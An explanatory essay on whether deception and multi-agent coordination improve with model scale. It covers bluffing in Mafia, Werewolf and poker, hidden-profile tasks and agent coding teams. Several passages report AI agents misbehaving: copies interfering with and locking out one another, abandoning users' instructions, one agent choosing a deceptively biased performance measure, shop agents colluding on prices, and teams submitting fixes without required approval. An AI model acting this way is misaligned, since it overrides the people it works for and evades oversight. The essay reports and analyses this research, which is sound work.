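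### How often a poker player should bluff

Suppose two poker players reach the final round of betting with 100 chips in the pot, and one of them bets 100. The bettor's hand is either certain to win or certain to lose, and the other player doesn't know which. By calling, that player risks 100 chips to win 200, the pot plus the bet. If a share b of the bets are bluffs, calling earns an average of

200b − 100(1 − b) = 300b − 100

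Folding earns 0. Calling earns the same when b is one third, so at that frequency the caller gains nothing by calling more or less often.

To see why the bettor wants this, suppose 40 of every 100 hands are winners and the bettor always bets them. The table shows what happens if the bettor also bets some of the 60 losing hands and the caller knows how many.

| Losing hands bet | Bluffs as a share of bets | Average result of calling | Caller's best reply | Bettor's total from 100 hands |
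|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | −100 | Always fold | 4,000 |
| 20 | 33% | 0 | Either | 6,000 |
| 60 | 60% | +80 | Always call | 2,000 |

A bettor has to bluff sometimes to get calls on winning hands, but one who bluffs with every losing hand gets called every time. For a bet of B into a pot of P, the right share of bluffs is B ÷ (P + 2B), measured as a fraction of all bets rather than of weak hands. That is one third for a bet the size of the pot and one quarter for a bet of half the pot.

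The caller also has to mix calls and folds. A bluff risks 100 to win 100, so it breaks even if the caller calls half the time. Against someone who always folds, the bettor should bluff with all 60 losing hands and would earn 10,000. The one-third rule protects the bettor against a good opponent, but it isn't the most profitable strategy against a bad one.

One successful bluff is very weak evidence of skill, because a player who bluffs far too often will also succeed sometimes. Researchers have to count bluffs across many hands.

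### Where the claim began

The claim that deception emerges in more advanced models goes back to three papers from 2023. *Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, 2023) tested ten models on short written problems. In one, a burglar asks which of two rooms contains an expensive item. The prompt says "you" want to prevent the theft, and the model has to choose which room to point out. GPT-4 chose the wrong room, as the goal required, 98% of the time. In a similar problem with a misleading label on a box, it succeeded every time. An earlier model, text-davinci-003, averaged 63% on the deception tasks, and GPT-2 XL averaged 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

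In a harder version, a friend warns that the burglar expects a trick, so the way to mislead him is to tell the truth. GPT-4 told the truth in only 12% of the room problems and 62% of the box problems. Asking it to reason step by step raised these figures to 70% and 73%. Counting false statements would have scored this test backwards, because the true statement was the deceptive one.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) points out that the prompts in these problems described what each character knew and supplied a goal that only deception could achieve. The results show that the models could reason from those facts, but not that they had formed an aim to deceive. When Hagendorff removed the goal, ChatGPT and GPT-4 chose the misleading option in 17% of cases on average. Some of these may have been mistakes. Without a reason to mislead, GPT-4 almost never pointed out the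 wrong room, but it put the label on the wrong box 23% of the time.

The ten models differed in training as well as size. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) review this work in *Understanding Large Language Models* and find it unclear whether the improvement came from larger models, more text to memorise or newer training methods.

*Hoodwinked* (O'Gara, 2023) used a game instead of written problems. Four players search a house for a key to escape, and one of them has secret instructions to kill the others. After each murder, the survivors each make a statement and then vote on whom to banish. The table shows how often they banished the killer, in percent, so a lower number is better for the killer.

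| Other players | Ada as killer | Curie as killer | GPT-3.5 as killer | GPT-4 as killer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada (GPT-3) | 32 | 48 | 14 | 25 |
| Curie (GPT-3) | 40 | 56 | 12 | 28 |
| GPT-3.5 | 72 | 68 | 43 | 43 |
| GPT-4 | 66 | 72 | 46 | 26 |

O'Gara compared every pair of killers against each group of opponents, and the more advanced killer did better in 18 of the 24 comparisons. On average, players banished the less advanced killers in 51% of games and the more advanced ones in 36%.

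Nearly all of this advantage comes from the step between GPT-3 and the later models. The later model did better in all 16 comparisons across that step, but the more advanced model did better in only two of the other eight. GPT-4 was no better than GPT-3.5 overall. The closest thing here to a test of size is the comparison between the two GPT-3 models, Curie and Ada. Curie is larger but did worse than Ada in three comparisons out of four, although the difference is small enough to be chance. The models after GPT-3 were also trained for conversation, which could easily help a killer deflect suspicion.

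The discussion seems to have helped the more advanced killers, since they killed in front of a witness about as often as the others did. Players who had seen nothing, and had to rely on the discussion, were less likely to vote for the more advanced killer in 19 of 24 comparisons. But the lies worked best on weaker models. Among Curie players who had witnessed the murder, 82% voted correctly without a discussion and 70% after one, while GPT-3.5 witnesses always voted correctly. A GPT-3.5 killer was also three to four times as likely to be caught by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 as by either GPT-3 model.

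In *Exploring Large Language Models for Communication Games*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023) had seven copies of GPT-3.5 play Werewolf, a party game in which secret werewolves kill villagers at night and everyone votes on a suspect by day. They did not train the model, but gave it notes on earlier games. Werewolves claimed to be villagers, and a seer, who is on the villagers' side, invented an event to hint at what it had learned. The researchers called such behaviour emergent because they had not explicitly programmed it.

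This behaviour is "emergent" in the looser sense, and an experiment with only one model can't show the effect of scale. The prompts also explained each role's aims and included basic strategy advice from human play. The researchers saw similar behaviour when they replaced "werewolf" with unrelated names such as "pretty girl", so the word itself probably didn't trigger it. But a model could still recognise the game from its rules. Large models also don't always play well. *Strategy Adaptation in Large Language Model Werewolf Agents* (2025) reports that Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, both with at least 70 billion parameters, could not play its version of Werewolf properly.

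### How much a win depends on the other players

In all of these games, a killer's record depends on how good the others are at catching it. Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, designed a game called Mini-Mafia to separate the killer's skill from theirs. It starts after a murder, with three survivors: the mafioso who committed it, a detective who knows this, and a villager who knows nothing. They talk for two rounds and then vote. The mafioso and the detective normally accuse each other, so the villager usually decides the game.

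If p is the mafioso's chance of winning, then

ln[p ÷ (1 − p)] = v × (m − d)

where m measures how well the mafioso deceives, d how well the detective discloses the truth, and v how sensitive the villager is to the difference. Suppose the detective is better than the mafioso by 1. If v is 2, the mafioso wins 12% of games. If v is 1, it wins 27%, and if v is 0, the villager is guessing and the mafioso wins half. The mafioso is equally deceptive in all three cases.

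Costa and Vicente tested ten models over 14,000 games. The table shows each model's win percentage in each role, averaged over the same five choices of model for the other two players.

| Model | As mafioso | As villager | As detective |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 40 | 71 | 71 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 37 | 72 | 72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36 | 54 | 71 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 35 | 84 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 33 | 63 | 63 |
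| GPT-5 Mini | 28 | 58 | 74 |
| Mistral 7B | 27 | 56 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 25 | 59 | 68 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21 | 58 | 50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20 | 56 | 23 |

The three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters won 20% to 27% of their games as the mafioso, and the others won 25% to 40%. This is some evidence that stronger models deceive better, but the models come from several companies, so size may not be the reason. Even the best deceiver won less than the 50% it would have won if the villager had flipped a coin, because the detective was usually there to tell the truth.

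The models rank differently at detecting lies than at deceiving. Sonnet 4 was among the better deceivers, but as a villager it was no better than chance at identifying the mafioso. Grok 3 Mini, a cheap model, was the best detector by a wide margin. Across the ten models, the correlation between winning as the mafioso and winning as the villager is about 0.6, so a model's skill at deceiving only roughly predicts its skill at catching a deceiver. If deception improves faster than detection, deceivers will win more often even against equally advanced opponents.

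A mafioso can also win without deceiving anyone well. Opus 4.1 won 57% of its games as mafioso when GPT-4.1 Mini played both other roles, but only 15% when Grok 3 Mini did. In 70% of its games as detective, Llama 3.1 8B never revealed its role, which left the villager with no information for identifying the mafioso. Speaking order also mattered. Mafiosos that spoke last won 41% of games, compared with 35% overall, a gap as large as many of the differences between models.

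The models' ranking as deceivers changed with the prompt. When the researchers cut an explanation in the prompt from about 800 words to 12, the models' new scores as deceivers correlated at only about 0.5 with their original scores. So the benchmark partly measures how well a model uses the instructions it gets.

When a model wins as the deceiver in a game like Mafia, it shows that it can carry out an assigned lie well enough to fool a particular listener. The win doesn't show that the model knows when to bluff, because lying about its role is nearly always right in these games, where a mafioso that confesses loses at once. In poker, a player has to decide on each hand whether to bluff.

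### Werewolf and Mafia in 2026

A comparison with people would avoid some of the problems with weak opponents. *Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) compares 35 games of Mafia between GPT-4o agents with 28 between people. GPT-4 Turbo read each transcript and tried to name the two mafia players. It identified at least one in 52.3% of the GPT-4o transcripts and 58.6% of the human ones, and Kao and colleagues concluded that language models deceive more effectively than people.

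The evidence doesn't support such a strong conclusion. The human games had slightly fewer players on average, so random guessing would find at least one mafia player 40.3% of the time, compared with 37.8% in the GPT-4o games. Subtracting these rates shrinks the gap between the two groups from 6.3 points to 3.8. Even the full 6.3 points is smaller than its standard error, which is about 7 points if every transcript is treated as independent. The true uncertainty is larger because the researchers used each game several times, cutting it off after one day, two days and so on. For transcripts that ran to the fourth day, the order of the two groups reversed.

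The two sets of transcripts also differ greatly in length. GPT-4o's messages averaged 110 words and people's averaged 6. A GPT-4o game contained roughly 30,000 words and a human game about 430. A detector might struggle to find two mafia players in that much similar text even if they were poor liars. The researchers also treated everything a mafia player said as a lie, although mafia players often say true things.

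In the game Werewolf, language models write differently as werewolves than as villagers. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tells of a Lying Machine*, analysed 5,404 public messages from 150 games of Chinese Werewolf between 12 models, and compared ordinary werewolves with ordinary villagers. The werewolves used more words expressing certainty and more expressing uncertainty. Five language models that saw one message at a time guessed the speaker's side correctly 61% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

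Those traces may come from the role rather than from lying. Cui and colleagues did not check whether any message was true, and werewolves know things that villagers don't. They also gave six models the same public discussion and changed only their private instructions. Models told that they were werewolves and should speak as villagers used more words of certainty than models told that they were ordinary villagers. Private instructions alone can therefore change how a model talks, even before it produces any particular lie.

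Frontier models also play Werewolf in public competitions, and Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, reported that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places on Kaggle's Werewolf leaderboard in early 2026. But models play as both werewolves and villagers and get a single rating, so a model could reach the top mainly by catching werewolves rather than by bluffing. Kelly's example of good play is also about detection, since it involves noticing that another player's votes don't match its claims.

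Written advice is another reason for caution, because models were probably trained on many guides to Mafia and Werewolf, which explain when to accuse someone else or claim a false role. In Costa and Vicente's games, almost every accused mafioso responded by accusing someone else. A model that learned this tactic from a guide may use it well without necessarily having worked out for itself that the lie would help it win. Renaming the roles would not prevent a model from using the tactic.

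### Poker results by model size

Poker is a better test because players have no role card with instructions on when to bluff, and a solver can calculate how often bluffing is worthwhile. In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had several sizes of Qwen2.5 play against four conventional poker programs, 100 games each. They used Leduc Hold'em, a very small poker game, and Limit Texas Hold'em, in which the size of each bet is fixed. The table shows the average number of chips won or lost per opponent.

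| Parameters | Leduc Hold'em | Limit Texas Hold'em |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | −135.5 | −205.8 |
| 7 billion | −73.0 | −121.6 |
| 72 billion | −9.1 | −44.6 |

The clearest evidence that size helps in a game where bluffing matters comes from comparing three models in one family. The larger model did better in 15 of the 16 comparisons between neighbouring sizes. Still, every language model in the study, including GPT-4o and o4-mini, lost to the programs that approximate an optimal strategy.

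Chip counts don't show whether the larger models bluffed better, because those models could have lost less by folding bad hands, judging their cards correctly or making fewer absurd bets. In one example, the smallest model held a three and a ten, reasoned correctly that the hand was weak and that it should fold, then raised. The raise would have looked like a bluff to an opponent, but the model's reasoning contained no plan to bluff. Dai and colleagues call this a gap between knowing and doing. A language model that rated samples of the reasoning found that larger models' actions matched their reasoning more closely, so some of the smaller models' apparent bluffs may have been accidents that become rarer with size.

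In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) examined individual decisions instead of winnings. They tested three models with 12 to 14 billion parameters on five games with hidden information, against four kinds of opponent, and compared each choice with a near-optimal strategy. One of the games was Kuhn poker, in which the pot holds two chips and a bet is one chip, so a quarter of bets should be bluffs.

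The near-optimal strategy varied its action in 38 of the combinations of model, game and opponent tested with randomness switched off. In ten of those 38, the model always took the same action, whatever it could see. A poker player like that bets either every hand or none, so it can bluff at the right frequency only by luck. Adding a little randomness made such rigid play much less common.

Kingston and colleagues also asked the models what they thought the opponent was holding. The models' actions were a best response to their own stated beliefs 39% to 53% of the time, when random choice would give 36% to 38%. The researchers asked about beliefs separately from actions, so the models may have acted on beliefs they didn't state. But if the models' actions really are this loosely connected to their beliefs, good theory of mind would not by itself produce good bluffs. The three models are too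 close in size to show whether larger models act more consistently with their beliefs.

### Tournaments between frontier models

Poker tournaments use much stronger models but give less information about bluffing. Rocking Robots' *LLMs sit down at the poker table and show their limits* reports that nine models played no-limit Texas Hold'em for five days in PokerBattle.ai, nearly 4,000 hands each. OpenAI's o3 won. tbreak's *OpenAI o3 wins AI poker tournament* reports that Claude came second although it rarely bluffed, and Grok 4 came third although it bluffed too much. Since two models with opposite faults finished next to each other, a high place is poor evidence that a model bluffs at the right frequency.

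Luck could also explain much of that order. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) reports that its poker program beat an earlier champion program by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands, with a margin of error of 4.1 after 150,000 hands. (A big blind is the larger of the forced bets that start a hand.) If luck varied by a similar amount at PokerBattle.ai, the margin of error after 4,000 hands would be about 25 big blinds per 100 hands, while strong professionals win about 5. This estimate is rough because the benchmark match had only two players, but a few thousand hands is clearly a small sample. The benchmark uses a statistical method that removes some of the luck, so it needs only about a tenth as many hands.

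Vals AI's *Poker Agent* ran a longer competition, with 17 models and 20,000 hands at tables of ten. GPT-5.2 came first, but only slightly ahead of Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, which cost much less to run. Because models in such tournaments play against one another, one that bluffs far too often can profit if its opponents fold too easily. *Poker Arena* scores seven frontier models on nine aspects of play, including bet sizing, because a single total doesn't show which skills a model has.

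Some researchers have concluded that models need poker training or outside help. *SpinGPT* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model first to play like a professional and then on hands from a solver. Dai and colleagues trained a model on expert examples and then with reinforcement learning, which made its explanations sound more professional but left its play short of the optimal strategy. They got their best results by letting the model query a solver, so the solver calculated how often to bluff instead of the model. But *PokerSkill* (2026) argues that language models can play at expert level with neither training nor a solver, so the failures of older models may not persist in newer ones.

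A direct test of scale would put different sizes of one model in the final-round situation with 40 winning and 60 losing hands, and count their bluffs. A model that bets all the winners should bluff with about 20 of the losers. If larger models came closer to 20 without poker training or a hint in the prompt, that would be good evidence that bluffing at the right frequency comes with scale. Chip totals can't show this, because a model that never bluffs can still improve its results by folding more of its bad hands.

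## Group abilities that lag behind individual ability

Agents in a group need several abilities that they rarely need alone, such as catching a bluff. Anthropic tested its Claude models on several of these abilities in August 2026 and concluded that coordination "doesn't naturally emerge from stronger intelligence", though its own results and those of outside tests are more mixed.

| Ability | Trend in newer models |
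|---|---|
| Spotting a source that lies | Improving |
| Settling conflicting tasks | Improving |
| Pooling private facts | Uneven |
| Working on the same code | Uneven |
| Avoiding identical choices | Unresolved |

Most of the Claude models in these tests belong to three classes. Sonnet models are the cheapest and least capable, Opus models are more capable, and Mythos models are the most capable.

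### A source that lies

In one experiment, an agent makes 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it can't see. Four scripted scouts send it partly overlapping reports, and one scout lies at a fixed rate. Nobody warns the agent that any scout might be unreliable.

Suppose two honest scouts report traffic speeds of 50 and 48 km/h on a road, and the liar reports 10. An agent that trusted all three would average the reports to 36 and take a different road that moves at 40. An agent that noticed the contradiction would ignore the liar and estimate 49.

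Mythos 5 still got about 85% of its routing decisions right as the lies became more frequent, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Newer models generally came closer to an ideal listener, which stops trusting the liar once two other scouts have contradicted it. The models ranked in the same order in four scenarios.

General capability probably explains much of this, because the agent has to remember earlier reports and notice when they conflict. The liar is also easy to catch compared with a poker player. A liar that told the truth until an important decision would give the agent much less evidence.

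### Conflicting tasks

Anthropic also told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The copies' instructions were incompatible, and they had four hours. Anthropic ran this test 120 times per model.

Copies of every model soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to interfere with one another's work. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one agent forcing out the others or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce that all three agents accepted. In many of the successful runs, agents apologised, undid their interference, explained the conflict and asked a person to step in.

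The truce rate measures only how a run ended. Mythos-class models often locked the other agents out before making peace, so a score that counted the harm done during the run would show less progress. Anthropic warns that more capable models can take forceful action faster.

A truce can also leave a user without what they asked for. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to keep whichever of the three versions performed best, and the losing agents abandoned their users' instructions. One agent, working in Rust, looked for a performance measure that would seem neutral to the others but favour Rust. This is close to a bluff because it depended on the others not knowing why the agent preferred that measure.

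The three agents were copies of one model, so the 98% is a self-play result. Agents from different companies may find it harder to agree on how to stop.

### Pooling private facts

Suppose four agents have to choose between two job candidates. All four know the same three strengths of candidate A. Candidate B has four equally important strengths, but each agent knows only one of them, and no two know the same one. Every agent therefore knows three strengths of A and one of B, and prefers A. They would find that B is better, by four strengths to three, if they listed everything they know, but if they start by naming their favourite, they discover that they all agree and may stop there.

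Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Stasser and Titus introduced it in 1985 to study human groups, according to *Consilience* (2026). *Consilience* also cites a review showing that such groups talk far more about facts everyone knows than about facts only one member knows.

For each model, Anthropic gave groups of four agents 400 decisions of this kind, each with two options. At least three of the four agents voted for the better option in about 85% of cases with Mythos 5, but in only 17% to 36% with the other models. One agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Four agents flipping coins would reach such a majority in 31% of cases, so the other models' groups did little better than guessing, and some did worse.

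The figures look more like a jump at Mythos 5 than a rise with model intelligence, which is how Anthropic describes them. Counting majorities may exaggerate the jump. If each agent votes correctly with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least three correct votes out of four is 4p³(1 − p) + p⁴. This is 18% when p is 0.4 and 82% when p is 0.8, so doubling the accuracy of each vote would more than quadruple the group's score. Agents that have just talked to each other don't vote independently, but the share of individual votes that were correct would still be a useful check.

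Other developers' models have the same weakness. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) tested 15 models on 65 hidden-profile tasks. Groups averaged 30.1%, while single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7%. In one task, the agents choose where to send people in an emergency. One agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Neither fact rules out the bridge by itself, so neither agent has an obvious reason to stress what it knows.

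Li and colleagues conclude that neither scale nor individual reasoning reliably predicts how well a group will do. But their results for Google's models suggest some connection, since Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 39%, Flash 55% and Pro 67%, the same order as their general capability. The GPT-5 variants support the conclusion better, since they did not do much better than the smaller and older GPT-4.1 mini.

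To find out where groups go wrong, Li and colleagues changed how the agents talked. The table shows percent accuracy on 18 of the tasks.

| Discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 4 | 17 |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 24 | 71 |
| Agents share one or two facts and an objection, then sum up and vote | 80 | 73 |
| Every agent states all its facts at the start | 93 | 98 |

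The agents nearly always reached the right answer once they had the facts, so the main problem in these tasks was getting them to share what they knew. The size of the gains is uncertain, because Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 55% across all 65 tasks but only 17% on these 18. Telling agents to share the facts also worked less well than ensuring that the facts were shared. On the three tasks that the researchers wrote by hand, GPT-4.1 groups scored 23% normally and 47% when the prompt told them to share everything.

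Agents can also have trouble using the facts. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026) treats disclosing evidence and using it as separate bottlenecks, and finds that its model gave a fact more weight merely because the fact was labeled as held by several members.

People find these tasks hard too. On Li and colleagues' three handwritten tasks, human accuracy was 13% before discussion, 39% after it, and 60% when each person had all the facts. Discussion therefore closed about half of the gap between people's initial accuracy and their accuracy with full information, compared with about a third for GPT-4.1. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), 138 groups of three people did a similar hiring task. A language model that led the discussion raised the rate of correct agreement from 32.6% to 56.5%, although it knew neither the candidates' ratings nor the right answer. A model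 can evidently help a group share facts when assigned to do so, even though groups of models often fail to share facts on their own.

### Two halves of a maze

Agents in a hidden-profile task don't know that their facts differ. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) gave two agents copies of the same small maze, with question marks replacing about half the squares in each copy, so the agents could see where they lacked information. The two copies together show the whole maze, and the agents must agree on every move. The score is the share of the shortest route that they complete, so a pair that gets stuck two moves from the exit on an eight-move route scores 0.75.

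About half of the 32 models solved nearly every maze alone, and roughly two thirds did about as well when one agent received both half-hidden copies. When each copy went to a separate agent, nearly every model did worse. Larger models and reasoning models tended to do better, although Grok 3 did worse than Grok 3 mini. Distilled models, which developers train to imitate larger ones, declined the most.

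Some pairs of agents failed because they never agreed on a notation. Two copies of Grok 3 gave squares as coordinates, but one put the row first and the other put the column first. The start and the exit were at (1,1) and (5,5), which read the same either way, so the agents had no early sign of the mismatch. Two agents that disagree about what a light means fail in the same way, but these agents could have settled the question by talking.

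Stronger models often did settle on a coordinate system. OpenAI's o3 opened by defining its coordinates and asking for the squares it was missing. When o3 worked with GPT-4.1 mini, the pair scored 0.77 if o3 wrote first and 0.62 if GPT-4.1 mini did, partly because o3 tended to copy its partner's looser style. A single opening message from o3 also greatly improved the results of two weak agents that then finished the maze on their own, even though o3 had seen only half the squares.

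Davidson and colleagues interpret the gap as evidence that collaboration is a separate ability that current training misses. The effect of one message suggests, more specifically, that the weaker models could work with a clear notation but often didn't establish one themselves. Small models still had this problem a year later. In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026), GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% of mazes alone, but groups that communicated freely almost never succeeded. Groups did better when they exchanged probabilities instead.

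### Working on the same code

Agents don't need to coordinate much if their work doesn't overlap. Anthropic had 45 agents look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects, with a forum for sharing findings. With Mythos Preview, an earlier Mythos model, the team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about 10 per million. Agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million, or about 3 per million. But roughly half of the team's flaws were outside the core code that the separate agents were told to search. Within the core code, the two methods found flaws at about the same rate. They had only 12 flaws in common, so using both methods would find more than either alone.

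The game-building experiment was harder because each agent's code had to work with everyone else's. Groups of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. Agents submitted each finished change as a pull request, a proposal to merge it into the shared version. Anthropic recorded what fraction of pull requests the agents merged and how much code they shared.

For one file, an agent's code-sharing score is the fraction that other agents wrote. The overall score averages these fractions, giving more weight to files where the agent wrote a larger part itself. Suppose an agent wrote 90% of one file and 20% of another. Its score is

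(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.9 + 0.2) = 0.23

An agent that never touches a file with anyone else's code in it scores 0.

In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but both merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of theirs, but they avoided conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files, so their code-sharing scores were low. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with a fairly high code-sharing score. Telling the agents which teams to form, or making one of them chief executive, made little difference.

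Sonnet 5 had the best result on shared work, although it was behind on most other tests. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5* reports that the model performs close to Opus 4.8 but that Opus 4.8 is more generally capable. Anthropic also says in the system card that Sonnet 5 trails the Opus and Mythos classes in almost all cases.

It's less clear that the others were coordinating badly. Human programmers also divide a project so that they rarely edit the same file, and a low code-sharing score could mean either a sensible division of labour or agents ignoring each other. The quality of the games might have settled the question, but all the games were bad.

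### Coding agents in pairs

In experiments by Khatua and colleagues, pairs of coding agents did much worse than one agent working alone. Each of the 652 tasks has two features that involve the same or closely connected code, so overlap was hard to avoid, and the merged result has to pass the tests for both features.

The pairs spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, which reduced conflicts between their edits but did not significantly improve their success rate. In one case, two agents agreed on who would edit which lines but still failed because they never discussed what values the code should use. The researchers read 50 failed runs to find the cause. In 42%, one agent clearly described its work and the other ignored that work. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised. The other 26% failed because of poor communication, such as unanswered questions.

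Two later tests suggest that this weakness depends heavily on the model and the scaffold. CooperBench (2026) published a rerun with GPT-5.5 in May. *Relic* (2026) compared three arrangements of Claude Opus 4.6 on 47 of the tasks. The table shows success rates in percent, with Khatua and colleagues' original results in the first row.

| Model | One agent | Two equal partners | Team with more structure |
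|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | About 50 | 25 | Not tested |
| GPT-5.5 | 56 | 51 | 61 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55 | 28 | 60 |

With GPT-5.5, equal partners lost only about 5 points, which is close to the margin of error. The smaller loss could be due to the better model, but the rerun also used a different scaffold and let the agents share code directly. Sharing introduced a new failure, in which the agents copied from each other until both had identical code. This happened in 32% of pairs and usually meant that one of the features was lost. The structured team did better because one agent was in charge of combining the work, helped by a task list and shared notes.

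The Opus 4.6 comparison is cleaner because the model is the same throughout. Splitting the features between equal partners halved successes from 26 to 13, and adding software-enforced rules raised them to 28. The rules removed the loss, but two extra successes are too few to show that a pair is better than one agent.

Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, studied agents that don't communicate at all. In their example, one agent makes a shop's program faster by storing prices it has already looked up. Another adds a way to change many prices at once, without updating the stored copies. Each change works alone, but together they show customers old prices. On tasks built to cause this kind of clash, GPT-5.5's code failed after merging in 97% of 108 runs. A short, accurate message about the other agent's finished change fixed 82%.

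A current model can usually adapt to a partner's work if it knows exactly what the partner did. Agents working at the same time rarely know this, because the partner's change isn't finished. It's also unclear how often their changes clash. Xia and colleagues found one clash in 834 runs based on pairs of real changes to Django, a widely used web framework, perhaps because human reviewers had already made those changes compatible.

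In a company, different people also control different steps. *SWE-Team-Bench* (Wang, Yuan and Jiang, 2026) gave four or five agents separate private records and powers. One can edit the code, another must approve the edit and a third submits it. Claude Opus 4.7 teams completed the required steps in 84.8% of cases and Qwen3-32B teams in 4.4%, so stronger models seem much better at following a set procedure. But the best of three newer teams fixed only 35.2% of the bugs, and between 63% and 81% of the runs that followed every step still submitted a faulty fix. A single agent might have failed to fix some of these bugs too.

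The teams also differed when an agent whose approval they needed couldn't read its own records. Claude Opus 5.5 teams waited until they ran out of turns, whereas GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek-V3.2 teams usually submitted the fix without approval. A company might prefer the first failure, but none of the teams found a way to get the work done properly.

### Copies that make the same choice

When 30 agents in an early version of the game experiment started at the same moment, 18 of them named their branch (a separate working copy of the code) "mvp-game-loop", although they could have chosen almost any name. Two agents picked at random had a 35% chance of both having used that name. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents could write a short story on any subject, and several in different runs called their first one "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When a group had to make something impressive,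 over half of the agents built one of the same two kinds of program, even though they could talk to each other.

The agents shared a model and a prompt, so they tended to reach the same conclusions, much like the agents that crowded onto the losing side in the game that Chong and colleagues used. The harm depends on the task. Two stories with the same title cause no problems, but agents that shared a computer system with limited capacity all kept resubmitting their jobs. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117.

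Similar reasoning can also help agents coordinate in ways people don't want. Anthropic had three to eight agents run competing shops with the same costs and told each to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round, while those without one matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings.

Telling an agent to disagree does not reliably improve a group's accuracy. When Li and colleagues told one member of each four-agent group to argue against the others, GPT-4.1's accuracy on hidden profiles rose from 23% to 49%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 89% to 31%. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and come from different companies. It published no comparison of how often older and newer models make identical choices, so there is no evidence that newer models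 do so less often.

### Does stronger intelligence help?

Anthropic's conclusion is right if it means that a more capable model isn't automatically a better teammate. Sonnet 5's lead at shared work and GPT-5.4's poor coordination in Alem are both examples. *CoCoBench* (2026), which tests agents on several kinds of coordination in simulated physical tasks, found that success at one kind doesn't necessarily carry over to the others.

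Capability still helps, though. Mythos 5 did best at resisting a liar and at pooling facts, and its copies nearly always made peace. In CoCoBench, average success fell from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four. GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8 stayed fairly steady as teams grew, while a much smaller model, InternVL3.5-8B, fell from 16.9% to 7.7%.

None of this shows that scale alone was responsible. Anthropic describes Sonnet 5's training only in general terms, so practice with other agents could explain its lead on shared work. Anthropic also based the conflicting-tasks experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use, so it had a reason to train newer models to handle such conflicts better.

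Anthropic thinks the models already know that sources have their own interests and that a consensus can be wrong, but lack the disposition to act on this unprompted. The hidden-profile results fit that view, since the agents reasoned well about facts they had failed to bring up. If so, instructions or a better scaffold could supply much of what is missing without a larger model. *Relic* tested this with rules for working together that earlier agents had developed. New agents passed 25.4% of the tests without the rules, 34.6% when they could read the rules and 41.2% when software also enforced them. Reading the rules accounted for more than half of the gain, although the margins of error are wide.

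## How to test whether a new social behaviour has appeared

Suppose a company's newest model shares information its teammates need, and the older models didn't. The company may have trained the new model to do this, a new prompt may have suggested it, or the older models may have done it too rarely for anyone to notice. A good experiment rules out such explanations one at a time.

One example is a small task in which two agents fill orders for a shop. The clerk sees an order for five items and knows which replacements the customer will accept. The packer sees what is in stock and packs the parcel. The clerk has to pass on the order, the packer has to report any missing items, and the clerk has to choose replacements. They can exchange up to ten messages, but the prompt doesn't tell them to. The same steps would work for testing bluffing, using poker hands instead of parcels.

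### Fixing the claim and the score

"Larger models coordinate better" is too vague to test. A testable version is that, among models not trained for teamwork, those with more parameters pack a larger share of items correctly with an unfamiliar partner. The claim that coordination emerges is stronger, because it also requires the largest model to do better than the smaller models' results predicted. Before running any model, the researcher should write down which claim is being tested, how to score a parcel and what to do with unusable replies.

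Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) found in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* that these details can decide the result. They gave four agents short arithmetic tasks and a store for saving notes. The prompts presented the store as each agent's own and did not mention other agents, but all four shared it. Two agents each had half of one problem. In one run, the first had to add the digits of 861298, the second had to add the digits of 659838, and both had to report the product of the two sums, 34 × 39 = 1,326. Neither could do this without finding the other's result in the store.

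In one version of the experiment, GPT-5 nano agents read one another's entries in 17 of 50 runs, but this was weak evidence of coordination. No pair got the right answer, and in 61 of the 76 reads, the agent had gone back to a name it had used for its own note, often something generic like "calc", and another agent had since overwritten the note.

All 50 of Claude Haiku 4.5's runs in the same version were invalid because it often wrote some prose before its command, and the software accepted only the bare command. A more lenient rule would have accepted 308 of the 309 rejected replies. Small models may well make more formatting mistakes than large ones, so a strict rule could make scores rise with model size for reasons unrelated to teamwork.

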